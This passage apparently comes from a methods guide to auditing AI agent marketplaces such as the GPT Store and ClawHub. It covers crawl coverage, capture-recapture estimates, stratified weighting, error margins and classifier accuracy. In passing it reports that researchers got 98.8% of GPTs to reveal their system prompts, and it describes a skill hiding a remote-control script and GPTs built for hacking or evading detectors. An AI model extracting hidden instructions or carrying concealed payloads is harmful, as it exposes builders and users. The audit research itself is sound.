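| Custom GPT (Shen and colleagues) | Name, description, category, suggested prompts, creation date, latest update, conversation count, ratings, builder's ID and linked accounts, tools, IDs and types of knowledge files | System prompt, text of knowledge files, dates of earlier updates |
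| Skill on ClawHub (*Red Skills or Blue Skills*) | Registry data, latest version's details, comments, scan results, text files | Non-text files and very large files |
| ChatGPT app (Wang and colleagues) | Directory entry, publication date, code that runs in the user's browser | Code on the developer's server |

The most important omission is the system prompt, which holds the builder's instructions to a GPT. OpenAI's metadata include a field for it, but Shen and colleagues found that the field is empty unless the request comes from the builder's account. Anyone else has to try to get the GPT to reveal the instructions in conversation.

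A GPT's store page shows whether the GPT uses an external API, but no other details about the API. The metadata also include the API's address, its functions and how the GPT calls them, so an auditor can study where a GPT might send data without talking to it.

Directories sometimes add fields of their own. GPTs App has more than 20 for each GPT, including written reviews and a history of updates. Fields with similar names can have different meanings. According to *Agent Skills* (2026), the date in a skills.sh record is when the skill first appeared on that marketplace, which may be long after someone wrote it.

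Scraped conversation counts may also be inaccurate. Hou and Wang report that 262,473 GPTs, more than a third of their dataset, had only 10 conversations each. That many GPTs are unlikely to have stopped at exactly 10. More likely, the site displayed "10+" and the crawler dropped the plus sign.

### How crawls fail

Limits on requests are the most common problem, and they can be hard to notice afterwards. A search that returns exactly 1,000 results has almost certainly hit a cap. A block for sending too many requests may produce an empty page, and if the crawler treats that page as the end of the list, it misses everything after it without reporting an error. Guo and colleagues spread their queries over several internet addresses and varied the keywords, which gave them 18% more entries than the same crawl without these measures.

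A dead link shows that a GPT is no longer public, but not whether its builder deleted it or made it private, or whether OpenAI removed it. Of the 10,000 most popular GPTs that Zhang and colleagues tried to open in February 2024, only 7,706 were still public. Skills have the same problem when a marketplace only links to code stored elsewhere. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), which covered four marketplaces, had to exclude 2,067 skills because their repositories no longer existed.

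A stale copy is more misleading, since every record in it looks complete. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) drew a random 5% sample of Beetrove, 16,717 GPTs, and checked it against OpenAI's store. It found 1,813 of the GPTs (11%) inaccessible and fetched new metadata for the other 14,904, whose existing metadata dated from 19 March 2024. An auditor can recognize a stale copy by the absence of any creation or update dates after a certain day.

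A crawler can break when a site's layout changes. If the store moves the rating to another part of the page, the crawler may record a blank or the wrong content for every listing from then on. The crawler for *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) had a similar problem, retrieving only 1,520 skills from the 5,128 entries it found on ClawHub. When the researchers retried 286 of the failures, they could retrieve 269. The two main causes were a file path that had since disappeared and a bug that split authors' names in the wrong place if they contained a hyphen.

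The hyphen bug could make a crawler miss all of a publisher's skills at once. Two accounts were behind most of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, so a crawler that couldn't read their names would have missed most of that malware. The researchers could trace the bug only because their crawler had logged those 286 failures. It kept no record of the other 3,322, and they don't claim to know whether the missing skills resembled the ones they analysed.

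## Estimating what the crawl missed and correcting the sample

A crawler's log shows which downloads failed, but not which listings no search ever returned. These missing listings distort the audit's results if they differ from the rest. They often do, because whatever kept them out of the crawl (few users, a description in Korean, no stars on GitHub) may be correlated with the property the auditor wants to measure. This error is called sampling bias, and collecting more listings in the same way doesn't remove it.

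### Which listings a crawl tends to miss

| How the auditor finds listings | What the sample has too few of | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Store search results | Unpopular listings, which rank low | Total too low; effect on rates depends on what she measures |
| English search words | Listings in other languages | Total too low; violation rate slightly too low in the GPT Store |
| Lists of popular or recommended items | New, obscure and abandoned listings | Malware rate probably too low |
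| A minimum number of stars | New uploads | Malware rate probably too low |
| Public pages only | Agents shared by link or inside a company | Total too low; effect on rates unknown |

Auditing only the most popular GPTs can make one rate look too high and another too low. Zhao and colleagues found that seven of the 12 GPTs with the most conversations had actions, compared with about 3% of all GPTs in their data. An auditor who checked only popular GPTs would conclude that most GPTs can send data elsewhere through actions. The auditor would probably also find almost no malware, because most malware is too new to be popular.

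Some sampling biases have little effect on the overall estimate. In the data of Shen and colleagues, who searched with English words, Korean GPTs made up 6.3% of those that broke OpenAI's rules but only 2.1% of the others, so they broke the rules about three times as often as the average GPT. If the English words made the crawler miss half of all Korean GPTs, and the missing ones broke the rules at the same rate as those it found, adding them would raise the overall violation rate only from 0.27% to 0.28%.

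In general:

rate in the store = c × (rate among listings found) + (1 − c) × (rate among listings missed)

Here c is the coverage, the share of the store's listings that the crawl found. If c is 98%, the missed listings have to be very unusual to change the overall rate much. If c is 50%, the listings the crawl missed count as much as the ones it found. The auditor can't observe the rate among missed listings, so the practical task is to estimate c.

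### Three million GPTs created, 755,297 found

When the GPT Store opened in January 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* reported that users had created over three million GPTs in the previous two months. Shen and colleagues had found 755,297 by October. That is about 25% of OpenAI's figure, but this percentage is not necessarily the crawl's coverage.

The figure of three million includes GPTs that builders kept private or shared only by link or within a company. It probably also includes some that builders deleted before the crawler started in March. It leaves out GPTs made after January, so it is too low as a count of everything created by October.

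Su and colleagues suggest that private GPTs may explain why even the largest outside directory had fewer than 800,000 GPTs. This is plausible, but the public figures can't show how much of the gap private GPTs explain. The figures are equally consistent with 800,000 public GPTs, of which Shen and colleagues found nearly all, and with 1.5 million, of which they found half.

Directory totals are also an unreliable way to estimate what a crawl missed. Taken at face value, the size of GPTs App in March 2024 implies that the first round of Shen and colleagues' crawl found at most 64% of public GPTs. But the homepage of another directory, GPTs Hunter, advertised 507,000 GPTs when Su and colleagues could count only 323,000 in its categories. A directory may also include GPTs that someone submitted by link and that never appeared in the store's search.

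### Estimating the missing listings from two crawls

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch is an estimate of the share of the lake's fish that they caught the first time. The method is called capture-recapture, and it works for listings too, with the identifier as the mark:

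N = n₁ × n₂ / m

N is the estimated number of listings in the store, n₁ and n₂ are how many listings the first and second crawls found, and m is how many both found.

Suppose one crawl finds 500,000 GPTs and another finds 300,000, with 200,000 in common. The first crawl found two thirds of the GPTs in the second. If it also found two thirds of all the GPTs in the store, the store has 750,000. The two crawls together found 600,000 different GPTs, so both missed about 150,000.

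The formula assumes that the store stayed the same between the crawls, that the auditor matched the identifiers correctly, and that a GPT in one crawl was no more likely than any other to be in the second. The last assumption nearly always fails, since most ways of finding GPTs favour popular ones. Here is an invented store in which both crawls do:

| | In the store | First crawl | Second crawl | In both |
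|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular GPTs | 200,000 | 180,000 (90%) | 160,000 (80%) | 144,000 |
| Obscure GPTs | 800,000 | 320,000 (40%) | 140,000 (17.5%) | 56,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |

The bottom row has the same crawl totals as before, so the formula again gives 750,000, but this store has a million GPTs. Two independent crawls of these sizes would have shared about 150,000 GPTs. These shared 200,000 because both kept finding the same popular ones, and a larger overlap m lowers the estimate N.

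The usual margin of error does not reveal this problem. With counts this large, it is only about ±1,500 around an estimate of 750,000, which is 250,000 too low.

One remedy is to apply the formula to popular and obscure GPTs separately. That gives 180,000 × 160,000 / 144,000 = 200,000 popular GPTs and 320,000 × 140,000 / 56,000 = 800,000 obscure ones, which is exactly right. In practice, the estimate would still be somewhat low, because a GPT with 90 conversations is easier to find than one with none, even if the auditor classifies both as obscure.

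The estimate gets worse when one list feeds the other. Stein found that all 1,366 servers on two well-known lists had also turned up in searches of GitHub or Smithery. This makes m equal to n₂, so the formula gives N = n₁ and the search seems to have missed nothing, but any search would find well-known servers.

The estimate can also be too high. If one crawl uses English search words and the other Korean ones, they will have few GPTs in common even if the store isn't much larger than the two combined. A long gap between crawls has a similar effect, because a GPT deleted in March can't be in a crawl from June. And we can't use crawls to estimate the number of GPTs that had no chance of being in any of them, such as those shared only by link.

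An auditor with a single crawl can still get a rough lower bound on how many GPTs it missed if she recorded which search words returned each GPT. The statistician Anne Chao's estimator puts the number missed at f₁² / (2 × f₂) or more, where f₁ is the number of GPTs that exactly one word returned and f₂ is the number that exactly two words returned. If both are 100,000, the estimated minimum is 50,000. When many GPTs were returned by only one word, the crawl probably missed many others. The estimator assumes that the search words are independent, which is wrong for related words such as "hack" and "hacking".

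These calculations will still be possible after OpenAI retires custom GPTs, as long as researchers have kept their lists of identifiers. The newest GPTs in the Beetrove data that Zhao and colleagues used date from 20 January 2024, and Shen and colleagues began crawling on 26 March. A comparison of the two would have to exclude GPTs created after 20 January, and the estimate would still be somewhat too high because some GPTs disappeared in between.

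### The app sampling problem

Researchers studying mobile apps faced the same difficulty earlier. In *The App Sampling Problem for App Store Mining*, Martin, Harman and colleagues (2015) called it the app sampling problem, which arises whenever a study covers only some of a store's apps. Using more than 2.7 million user reviews, they grouped apps by whether they had all, some or none of each app's reviews. Price, rating and download rank differed significantly between the three groups. A study limited to apps with complete reviews therefore describes apps that differ from the rest in price and popularity, even if it is about something else, such as user complaints.

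This makes bias likely in many published studies, but it doesn't prove that any particular conclusion was wrong. Martin and colleagues also found some trends that held in all three groups, and they propose looking for such trends when the bias is unavoidable. This test is reasonable for audits of agents too. If GPTs with actions break the rules more often than those without in the popular, middling and obscure groups, a skewed sample is less likely to have produced the pattern.

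McIlroy, Shang and colleagues (2017) collected Google Play reviews every day for two months for *User Reviews of Top Mobile Apps in Apple and Google App Stores*, because the store displayed only an app's 500 latest reviews. The most reviewed app received 43,000 reviews in that time, so a single visit at the end would have captured about 1% of them. With daily visits, only 20 of the 10,713 apps ever reached the 500-review limit.

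McIlroy and colleagues found that free apps received an average of seven reviews a day, while an earlier study of Apple's store by Pagano and Maalej found about 37. Differences between the stores may explain part of the gap. But McIlroy and colleagues also deliberately chose free apps that were already popular a year earlier, while the earlier study may have included new apps, which get a burst of reviews on release. They acknowledge that their choice of apps might have biased the results.

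The studies also disagreed on whether an app's category affects how many reviews it gets. Two earlier studies found that it does, but McIlroy and colleagues found no such relation after accounting for downloads and new releases, which neither earlier study had done. It is therefore unclear how much the stores, the samples and the analysis each contributed to the disagreement.

Steinböck, Bleier and colleagues (2024) warn in *Comparing Apples to Androids* that samples drawn from Apple's and Google's app stores by identical criteria may still contain very different apps. The 1,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub and the 1,000 most popular servers in an MCP registry would be at least as hard to compare.

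### Drawing from groups and weighting the results

Even with a complete list, an auditor has more listings than she can test. Shen and colleagues estimated that sending one prompt to every GPT would have taken four to six years at the rate OpenAI allowed. Most auditors therefore test a sample, and the way they choose it can introduce a new bias.

The simplest method is to give every listing the same chance. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* did this with its random 5% of Beetrove, and only afterwards sorted the GPTs by popularity into a top 35%, a middle 30% and a bottom 35%. Because the sorting came after the draw, the overall rates need no correction for popularity. (They still describe Beetrove, which may not match the store. Some 46% of its GPTs had no category, against 22% of the ordinary GPTs that Shen and colleagues found.)

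A random procedure can still favor some items over others. *On the Unicity of Smartphone Applications* (2015) examines how often a combination of apps is found on only one person's phone. Earlier studies had picked a random user and then a random set of that user's apps, so a combination installed by a thousand people was far more likely to be selected than one installed by a single person. This over-represented common combinations and made the estimated share of unique ones too low. An auditor who finds skills by looking at what random users have installed would make the same mistake if she reported the result as a share of all skills.

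About 89% of the ordinary GPTs in Shen and colleagues' data had 100 interactions or fewer, so a simple random sample, which gives every GPT an equal chance of selection, consists mostly of GPTs that hardly anyone uses. To learn more about the popular ones, an auditor can use stratified sampling, dividing the list into groups (strata) and drawing separately from each.

*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* took this approach. It divided 100,000 GPTs into three groups by number of conversations (more than 1,000, 100 to 1,000, and fewer than 100) and drew 10,000 in total, aiming for a balanced mix. Its description of the sampling doesn't give the size of each group, so the figures below are invented. They assume that 90% of the GPTs are in the least used group and that an auditor tests 3,000 from each group.

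| Conversations | GPTs in the group | Tested | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 180 (6%) | 1.33 | 240 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 90 (3%) | 2 | 180 |
| Fewer than 100 | 90,000 | 3,000 | 30 (1%) | 30 | 900 |
| Total | 100,000 | 9,000 | 300 (3.3%) | | 1,320 (1.3%) |

Without weighting, the sample's violation rate is 3.3%, two and a half times the true 1.3%, because popular GPTs violate more often and make up a third of the sample but only 4% of the list. If obscure GPTs had violated more often instead, the unweighted rate would have been too low.

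An auditor can correct the estimate by weighting each tested GPT by one divided by its chance of selection (its inverse-probability weight). An obscure GPT had a 3,000 in 90,000 chance, or one in 30, so it represents 30 GPTs. A popular one had a three in four chance, so it represents 1.33. The weights of the violating GPTs add up to 1,320, which is the correct total.

Weighting makes the overall estimate less precise. Nearly 70% of the estimated violations are based on 30 GPTs in the bottom row, so a few more or fewer there would change the result noticeably. The margin of error is about ±0.3 percentage points, compared with roughly ±0.2 for a simple random sample of 9,000. In return, the auditor gets a much better comparison between groups.

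This matters more for some of the real study's results than for others. The study got 98.8% of the GPTs to reveal their instructions. If the three groups were equal in size and every GPT that didn't reveal its instructions was in the least used group, the rate in that group would still be above 96%, so no weighting could change the conclusion much.

The results on data collection are less reliable. Of the 10,000 GPTs, 1,568 (about 16%) provided external services, whereas Shen and colleagues found external APIs in 2.6% of ordinary GPTs. The sample's emphasis on popular GPTs probably explains much of that difference, although the two studies may also have counted services differently. The study of 10,000 GPTs found that 738 collected users' queries, which is 7.4% of the sample and 47% of those with external services. If the same 47% applied to a store where 2.6% of GPTs have such services,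 about 1.2% of all GPTs would collect queries.

Popularity groups can also go out of date. When *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis* refreshed its sample, total conversations rose from 2.5 million to 18 million, even though 1,813 of the 16,717 GPTs were no longer available, so many GPTs must have moved to a higher group. The weights should still use the group each GPT was in at the time of the draw, because that determined its chance of selection.

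Weighting by popularity does not correct for the 1,813 missing GPTs. Suppose the study had found a particular violation in 149 of the 14,904 remaining GPTs, or 1%. The rate in the original sample would be 0.9% if none of the missing GPTs had the violation and 11.7% if all of them did. The upper figure is very unlikely, but OpenAI removes GPTs for breaking its rules, so the missing ones may well have had a higher violation rate than the rest.

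### How far chance can move a rate

Even a perfectly drawn sample can by luck contain too many bad listings or too few. For a simple random sample of n listings in which a share p is bad, the 95% confidence interval is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If an auditor repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many listings. The margin is widest when p is 50%.

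Shen and colleagues labelled 459 GPTs by hand to choose a cut-off for their automated risk score, and used this worst case to calculate a margin of error of ±4.57 percentage points. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes a simple random sample, and theirs was stratified. They took 50 GPTs from each narrow band of scores from 0.5 upwards, except the highest band, from which they took nine. The margin therefore doesn't directly apply, and it doesn't cover GPTs that scored below 0.5.

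Their violation rate of 0.27%, by contrast, has no random sampling error, because they scored every GPT they had collected. Any error in it comes from missing GPTs or wrong labels, so a tiny confidence interval around it would be misleading.

The formula is also inaccurate when the sample contains only a few bad listings. Su and colleagues found that eight of 1,000 GPTs offered services that violated OpenAI's policy. The formula gives an interval of 0.25% to 1.35%, while Wilson's method, which handles small counts better, gives 0.4% to 1.6%. Neither interval accounts for the sample favouring GPTs that could run code or handle files.

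Samples drawn by publisher need a wider margin of error, because listings from one publisher tend to be alike. If an auditor picks 500 publishers at random and tests 20 skills from each, the 10,000 skills give less information than 10,000 independent draws would. She can estimate the equivalent number of independent draws by dividing the sample size by 1 + (b − 1) × ρ, where b is the number of skills per publisher and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). With a ρ of 0.2, the 10,000 skills give about as much information as 2,080 independent draws.

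Bootstrapping is an alternative that needs no estimate of ρ. The auditor redraws from her sample thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the rate varies. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) recommends it for checking whether results from large samples are stable. In this example she should redraw whole publishers, since redrawing single skills would ignore the similarity between skills from the same publisher.

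If an audit finds no bad listings in a sample of n, the true rate is probably below 3/n, by the rule of three. The ordinary formula doesn't work in this case because it gives a margin of error of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing n good listings in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 1,000 clean listings rule out rates above roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence, and ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean listings.

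Su and colleagues found no GPT among their 1,000 that sent users to a malicious website. Shen and colleagues later examined 755,297 GPTs and found 446 (about 0.06%) that displayed malicious domains. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 55% of the time, so the two findings don't conflict.

The rule of three assumes that the test detects every bad listing in the sample. If it detects only half, the bound doubles, to 0.6% for 1,000 listings.

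### Checking a published rate

Before relying on a headline such as "4% of skills are malicious", a reader can check six things:

- **The list.** Look for its source, its date and what it left out. A random sample of a popularity list is still a sample of popular items.
- **The groups.** If the auditor drew from several groups, the paper should give both the size of each group and the number tested. Without both, nobody can calculate the weights.
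- **The losses.** Compare the number of listings that dropped out before testing with the number of bad ones found. If more dropped out, the rate could be several times too low.
- **The margin.** It should fit the way the auditor drew the sample, especially if many listings came from a few publishers.
- **The zeros.** Replace "we found none" with 3/n, and raise that figure if the test misses some cases.
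- **A second list.** *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* advises repeating a study with a different sampling frame when the first is biased. Two rates that agree are more convincing if the lists come from unrelated sources, such as a store's own search and links that people posted elsewhere.

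## Classifying listings from their text and code

Once an auditor has a sample, she has to decide which listings are bad. The easiest way is static analysis, which means judging a listing from its text, code and metadata without running it. A language model can do this for a whole store, but people still have to check how often it is right.

### How GPTracker scored the GPT Store

Shen and colleagues classified the GPTs with GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. Each prompt contained a table of the forbidden scenarios and one GPT's name, description and suggested opening prompts. The model returned a risk score from 0 to 1 for each scenario it flagged the GPT as violating. They ran every query three times and averaged the scores, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes every time.

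To find a cut-off, they tried ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 on the 459 GPTs that two of them had labelled by hand. They chose the one with the best F1, which combines precision with recall (another name for sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best threshold was 0.70, which gave a precision of 0.741, a recall of 0.831 and an F1 of 0.784. A threshold of 0.90 would have raised precision to 0.814 but lowered recall to 0.208.

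In the whole collection, 3,166 GPTs reached 0.70. Two reviewers read them all and kept only those that both considered misused, which left 2,051.

| Forbidden scenario | Misused GPTs | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 | Hacking, getting around bans in games |
| Fraud | 544 | Disguising AI-written text |
| Economic harm | 338 | Sports betting |
| Pornography | 174 | Sexual chat, virtual girlfriends |
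| Physical harm | 156 | Weapons, warfare |
| Malware | 148 | Malicious code |
| Hate speech | 123 | Insults |
| Privacy violation | 50 | Finding people's data |
| Political lobbying | 26 | Campaign material |
| Government decisions | 8 | Migration and asylum |

The column adds up to 2,277 because some GPTs fall under several scenarios. No GPTs fell under child sexual abuse material. The categories cover a wide range of seriousness. "Fraud" includes academic dishonesty, so a GPT that hides a student's use of AI counts the same as one that runs a scam. One builder made 97 GPTs for evading AI detectors in four hours.

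### What the precision and recall describe

All 459 labelled GPTs had scored at least 0.5, so the recall of 0.831 measures only the share of misused GPTs in that group that the threshold caught. Misused GPTs that scored below 0.5 were not counted as misses, so recall across all GPTs could be lower.

The precision has a different problem, because the labelled GPTs were spread evenly across the score bands and the store's may not be. The number of misused GPTs in each band follows from the precision and recall at each threshold:

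| Risk score | GPTs labelled | Misused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 150 | 21 (14%) |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 50 | 18 (36%) |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 50 | 33 (66%) |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | 150 | 111 (74%) |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 50 | 42 (84%) |
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 9 | 6 (67%) |

The precision of 0.741 is the average for the 259 labelled GPTs that scored 0.70 or more. If most of the store's 3,166 suspects scored just above 0.70, the precision among them would be closer to 0.66.

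Only 65% of the suspects survived the final review, probably mainly because it was stricter. With the 459 GPTs, the two researchers settled their disagreements by discussion, whereas in the final review a single "no" removed a GPT. They disagreed on about 14% of the suspects in that review. If they had discussed those too, between 65% and 79% would have survived, which is compatible with a precision of 74%. Shen and colleagues reasonably describe their count as a conservative lower bound.

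The number of misused GPTs that scored below 0.70 is much less certain. The researchers checked 120 random GPTs that the classifier had rated harmless and found none misused. By the rule of three, that result rules out only misuse rates above 2.5%. A rate of 2.5% among the 752,131 GPTs below the threshold would mean about 18,800 misused GPTs, nine times as many as the study found. The real number is probably far lower. But the researchers would have needed to check about 1,100 random GPTs, and find none misused, to show that the classifier had missed fewer misused GPTs than it found.

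A search for the word "jailbreak" among the low-scoring GPTs found four misused ones, three of which had scored 0.69. Over a third of the labelled GPTs that scored between 0.65 and 0.70 were misused, so an auditor with a few spare days would do better to read more GPTs in that range than to sample more at random.

### Keywords and fixed rules

Word lists are appealing mainly because anyone can see why they flagged a listing. In *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) compiled a list of 31,783 "toxic" words in eight languages. They searched the instructions of 57,317 apps from five stores for these words and flagged every app with at least two. They also had a language model, Llama3-8B, score the same instructions for 14 kinds of toxic content.

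At least one of the two methods flagged 31,494 apps, but both flagged only 15,996, about half. Hou and colleagues consider the two sets of results largely consistent and use the overlap as their final count of apps with "malicious intent".

The words that turned up most often include "love", "power", "fight" and "intimate", so a relationship coach could easily be flagged. An app whose instructions forbid "violent" or "explicit" content could be flagged too, because both words are on the list. Counting an app only when the language model also flags it should remove many of these errors, but it also drops any harmful app that only one method flagged.

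Hou and colleagues' method for finding sensitive data makes similar mistakes about context. The service it ranked first for collecting too many sensitive types of data was the US National Park Service's, partly because of the word "passport". The word probably refers to the souvenir booklets that visitors get stamped at the parks.

The results of web domain checks also depend on the auditor's threshold. Hou and colleagues counted a builder's domain as suspect if at least one security vendor on VirusTotal had marked it malicious or suspicious, and 677 of 7,623 domains (8.9%) met that standard. Shen and colleagues required four vendors to mark a domain malicious, and only 50 of 26,275 (0.2%) met that standard. They also followed redirects, which exposed three builders whose domains looked clean but redirected visitors to malicious ones.

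Hou and colleagues found malicious instructions in only 106 of the 4,264 apps linked to their suspect domains, and conclude that a domain's reputation is an unreliable guide. This evidence is weak because nearly all the domains came from the GPT Store, where the team had obtained the instructions of only 3.5% of GPTs, so they couldn't have checked most of those apps. Shen and colleagues found that builders with malicious domains tend to write innocent descriptions, so a domain check is useful for finding GPTs that a text classifier would miss.

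### Embeddings, language models and trained classifiers

An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. An auditor can then flag any GPT whose description has an embedding close to that of a forbidden scenario. This can also flag harmless GPTs, because "detect AI-generated fake news" is very close to "generate fake news", since both are about the same subject.

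Shen and colleagues tested two embedding models on their labelled GPTs. At the best threshold, each had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of about 0.500. Flagging every GPT would have given about the same scores, because half of them were misused.

The test was somewhat unfair to embeddings, though, because it contained only GPTs that the language model had already rated suspicious. It included no obviously harmless GPTs, such as recipe helpers or holiday planners, to rule out. Embeddings might still be a way to discard that part of a store using little compute.

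Language models handle the fake-news problem better but haven't solved it. Shen and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-4o mini's false positives and found that 26 were GPTs meant to prevent misuse, such as scam detectors, and another 22 were games, fiction or role-play.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Asking for a "confidence score" instead of a "risk score" lowered precision on the labelled GPTs from 0.741 to 0.664. Repeating such an audit therefore requires the exact prompt and model version.

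Training a smaller model on hand-labelled examples can work better than prompting a large one. Carrillo and colleagues wanted to sort the parameters that GPTs send to outside services into categories of personal data, such as email addresses and medical history. They labelled 775 parameters and used them to train RoBERTa, an older and far smaller language model. It reached a macro F1 of 0.87, against 0.61 for GPT-4o. (Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.)

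But the 775 parameters covered 54 categories, or about 14 examples each, and the researchers deliberately added rare types. The score may therefore differ on the store's real mix of types.

Wu and colleagues got much better results from GPT-4o on a similar task. They gave it the five most similar labelled examples with each new description, and it chose the right type of data 91.5% of the time. The examples probably helped, but accuracy depends mostly on the common types, so this figure isn't directly comparable with a macro F1 of 0.61.

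People can review the items that any of these methods flags, as in GPTracker. This review removes false positives but doesn't find the misused GPTs that the classifier missed.

### How much agreement is due to chance

All these error rates depend on human labels, and people disagree about them. Shen and colleagues examined 120 of their own labeling disagreements. In 40 cases the GPT had a benign purpose but was easy to misuse, in 38 it had an alarming name such as "Poison Maker" but harmless opening prompts, and in 37 it was named after a real or fictional criminal.

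The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two people label the same way, but it can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 skills and each labels three as malicious, with no skill labeled malicious by both. They agree on 99.4% of the skills even though they disagree on every skill that either of them labeled malicious.

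Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each label. In this example it is 0.003² + 0.997², or about 99.4%, so kappa is roughly zero, where 1 means perfect agreement. The measure works for any number of reviewers.

Stein reports both figures for the study of MCP tools. Six people each labelled 100 servers, and eight people each labelled 100 tools, without seeing the answers from the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

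| What they labelled | Unit | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task domain, such as IT or healthcare | Server | 78% | 0.32 |
| Task domain | Tool | 74% | 0.57 |
| Perception, reasoning or action | Server | 78% | 0.5 |
| Perception, reasoning or action | Tool | 81% | 0.7 |
| General or narrow purpose | Server | 72% | 0.3 |

The main text reports 78% agreement and a kappa of 0.32 for classifying servers by task domain, and 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.7 for classifying tools as perception, reasoning or action. For servers alone, agreement is 78% on both questions, but kappa is lower for task domain (0.32) than for perception, reasoning or action (0.5).

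A likely reason is that 67% of the tools belong to software and IT, so people who answer "IT" whenever they are unsure will often agree by chance. If each kappa comes from the same comparison as the percentage beside it, chance alone would produce about 68% agreement on a server's task domain and 56% on whether it perceives, reasons or acts.

It isn't clear that they do. The main text describes the 0.32 as agreement among the human labellers, but the appendix gives it alongside their agreement with Claude. If it is agreement among the humans, it mainly shows that people find the task domains hard to tell apart, and is less informative about the model.

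The label for general or narrow purpose is the least reliable. Claude labeled about 21% of published servers general-purpose, so answering "narrow" every time would have matched Claude's labels on about 79% of a random sample, compared with 72% for the human experts.

Kappa is also useful for comparing methods. Hou and colleagues' word list and language model gave the same verdict on 73% of apps, but the kappa was only 0.44. Shen and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on 82% of the 459 GPTs and 86% of the final suspects. Their kappa rose only from about 0.63 to 0.64, so they had hardly become more consistent. A larger share of the final suspects were misused, which made agreement by chance more likely.

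Clearer instructions can improve agreement between labellers. In Carrillo and colleagues' study, three of the researchers labelled an initial 100 parameters and reached 0.59 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa. They discussed the difficult cases, such as whether a vague parameter called "user_input" could capture a whole conversation, and rewrote their guidelines. They reached 0.84 on the next 200 parameters.

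### Comparing what listings declare

Static analysis can also find contradictions between two parts of a listing. Hou and colleagues had a language model compare the descriptions of 42,892 apps with their instructions, and 35% scored below 0.6 out of 1 for consistency. One app was described as "the most secure AI source", but its instructions contained code for malware. Most mismatches were only details that differed or were missing. The method requires the instructions, which GPTs' public metadata don't include.

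The privacy policies of GPTs are easier to check. Every action must declare its parameters and link to a policy. Carrillo and colleagues compared the two in four steps:

1. They started with the 8,192 GPTs that had actions and kept the 5,286 whose parameters they could extract reliably.
2. RoBERTa sorted the 44,102 parameters into types of personal data or none.
3. A program called PoliGraph-er extracted what each privacy policy said about data collection, and GPT-4o mini matched those statements to the same types. A researcher checked 264 of the matches and found 88% correct.
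4. They rated each GPT's disclosure as complete if the policy covered every type of personal data the GPT sent, partial if it covered only some or was vague, and broken if it covered none or the policy was missing.

| Disclosure | GPTs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 792 | 15.0% |
| Partial | 2,258 | 42.7% |
| Broken | 2,004 | 37.9% |
| Not rated (policy not in English) | 232 | 4.4% |

Even the 15% figure overstates disclosure, because 753 of the 792 "complete" GPTs sent no personal data and so had nothing to disclose. The other 39 disclosed everything, but they are only about 1% of the roughly 3,950 GPTs that sent at least one type of personal data.

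However, Carrillo and colleagues defined personal data broadly. They classified 35% of the parameters as sensitive or identifying, but a third of these were web addresses or language settings. Without them, the share would be 23%. A GPT that sent a language setting also counted as complete only if its policy mentioned languages, and none of the 1,434 GPTs that sent a language setting had such a policy. Many of the omissions are therefore fairly harmless, but others are not, since the data also included 779 parameters for passwords and 5,083 that could capture part or all of a conversation.

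Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison but found only 5.8% of actions consistent with their policies. They counted each action once, however many GPTs used it, and included every type of data, personal or not. They also counted vague disclosures as consistent, which should have raised the figure.

The checker may have considerably understated how often policies disclose the data that actions collect. In a test on 625 data items, it caught 98.8% of the undisclosed or contradicted ones, but 13% of its flags were wrong. It often failed to match a search query to "all user input", or "sex" in a policy to "gender" in an action.

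These errors add up, because an action counts as consistent only if all its items pass, and nearly half of the actions collect five or more. If the checker wrongly flagged 30% of properly disclosed items, each independently, an action that properly disclosed all five of its items would pass only 17% of the time. The test results suggest that the real rate of wrong flags may have been higher, perhaps around half, though this estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the figures.

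Wu and colleagues examined privacy policies that appeared at least four times for different actions. A third belonged to outside companies such as Google or GitHub, 27% were empty, and 3.8% contained only a one-pixel image used to track visitors. OpenAI required a link to a policy but evidently didn't always check the linked page.

A parameter's declaration shows what data a GPT can send but not what it actually sends, so Carrillo and colleagues rebuilt three actions on their own servers and recorded what arrived. One action was meant to receive the user's original request with any names replaced by asterisks, but ChatGPT sent the whole prompt, including the names.

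## Testing how listed agents behave

An agent may behave very differently from what its listing describes. *Do Not Mention This to the User* describes a skill called math-calculator that performed calculations but also contained a script that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, a widely used GPT that offered only to search and summarize documents wrote a complete university essay on request. Other agents are less harmful than their listings suggest. Shen and colleagues found that the GPTs they had classified under hate speech answered fewer than half of the prompts that the GPTs themselves suggested.

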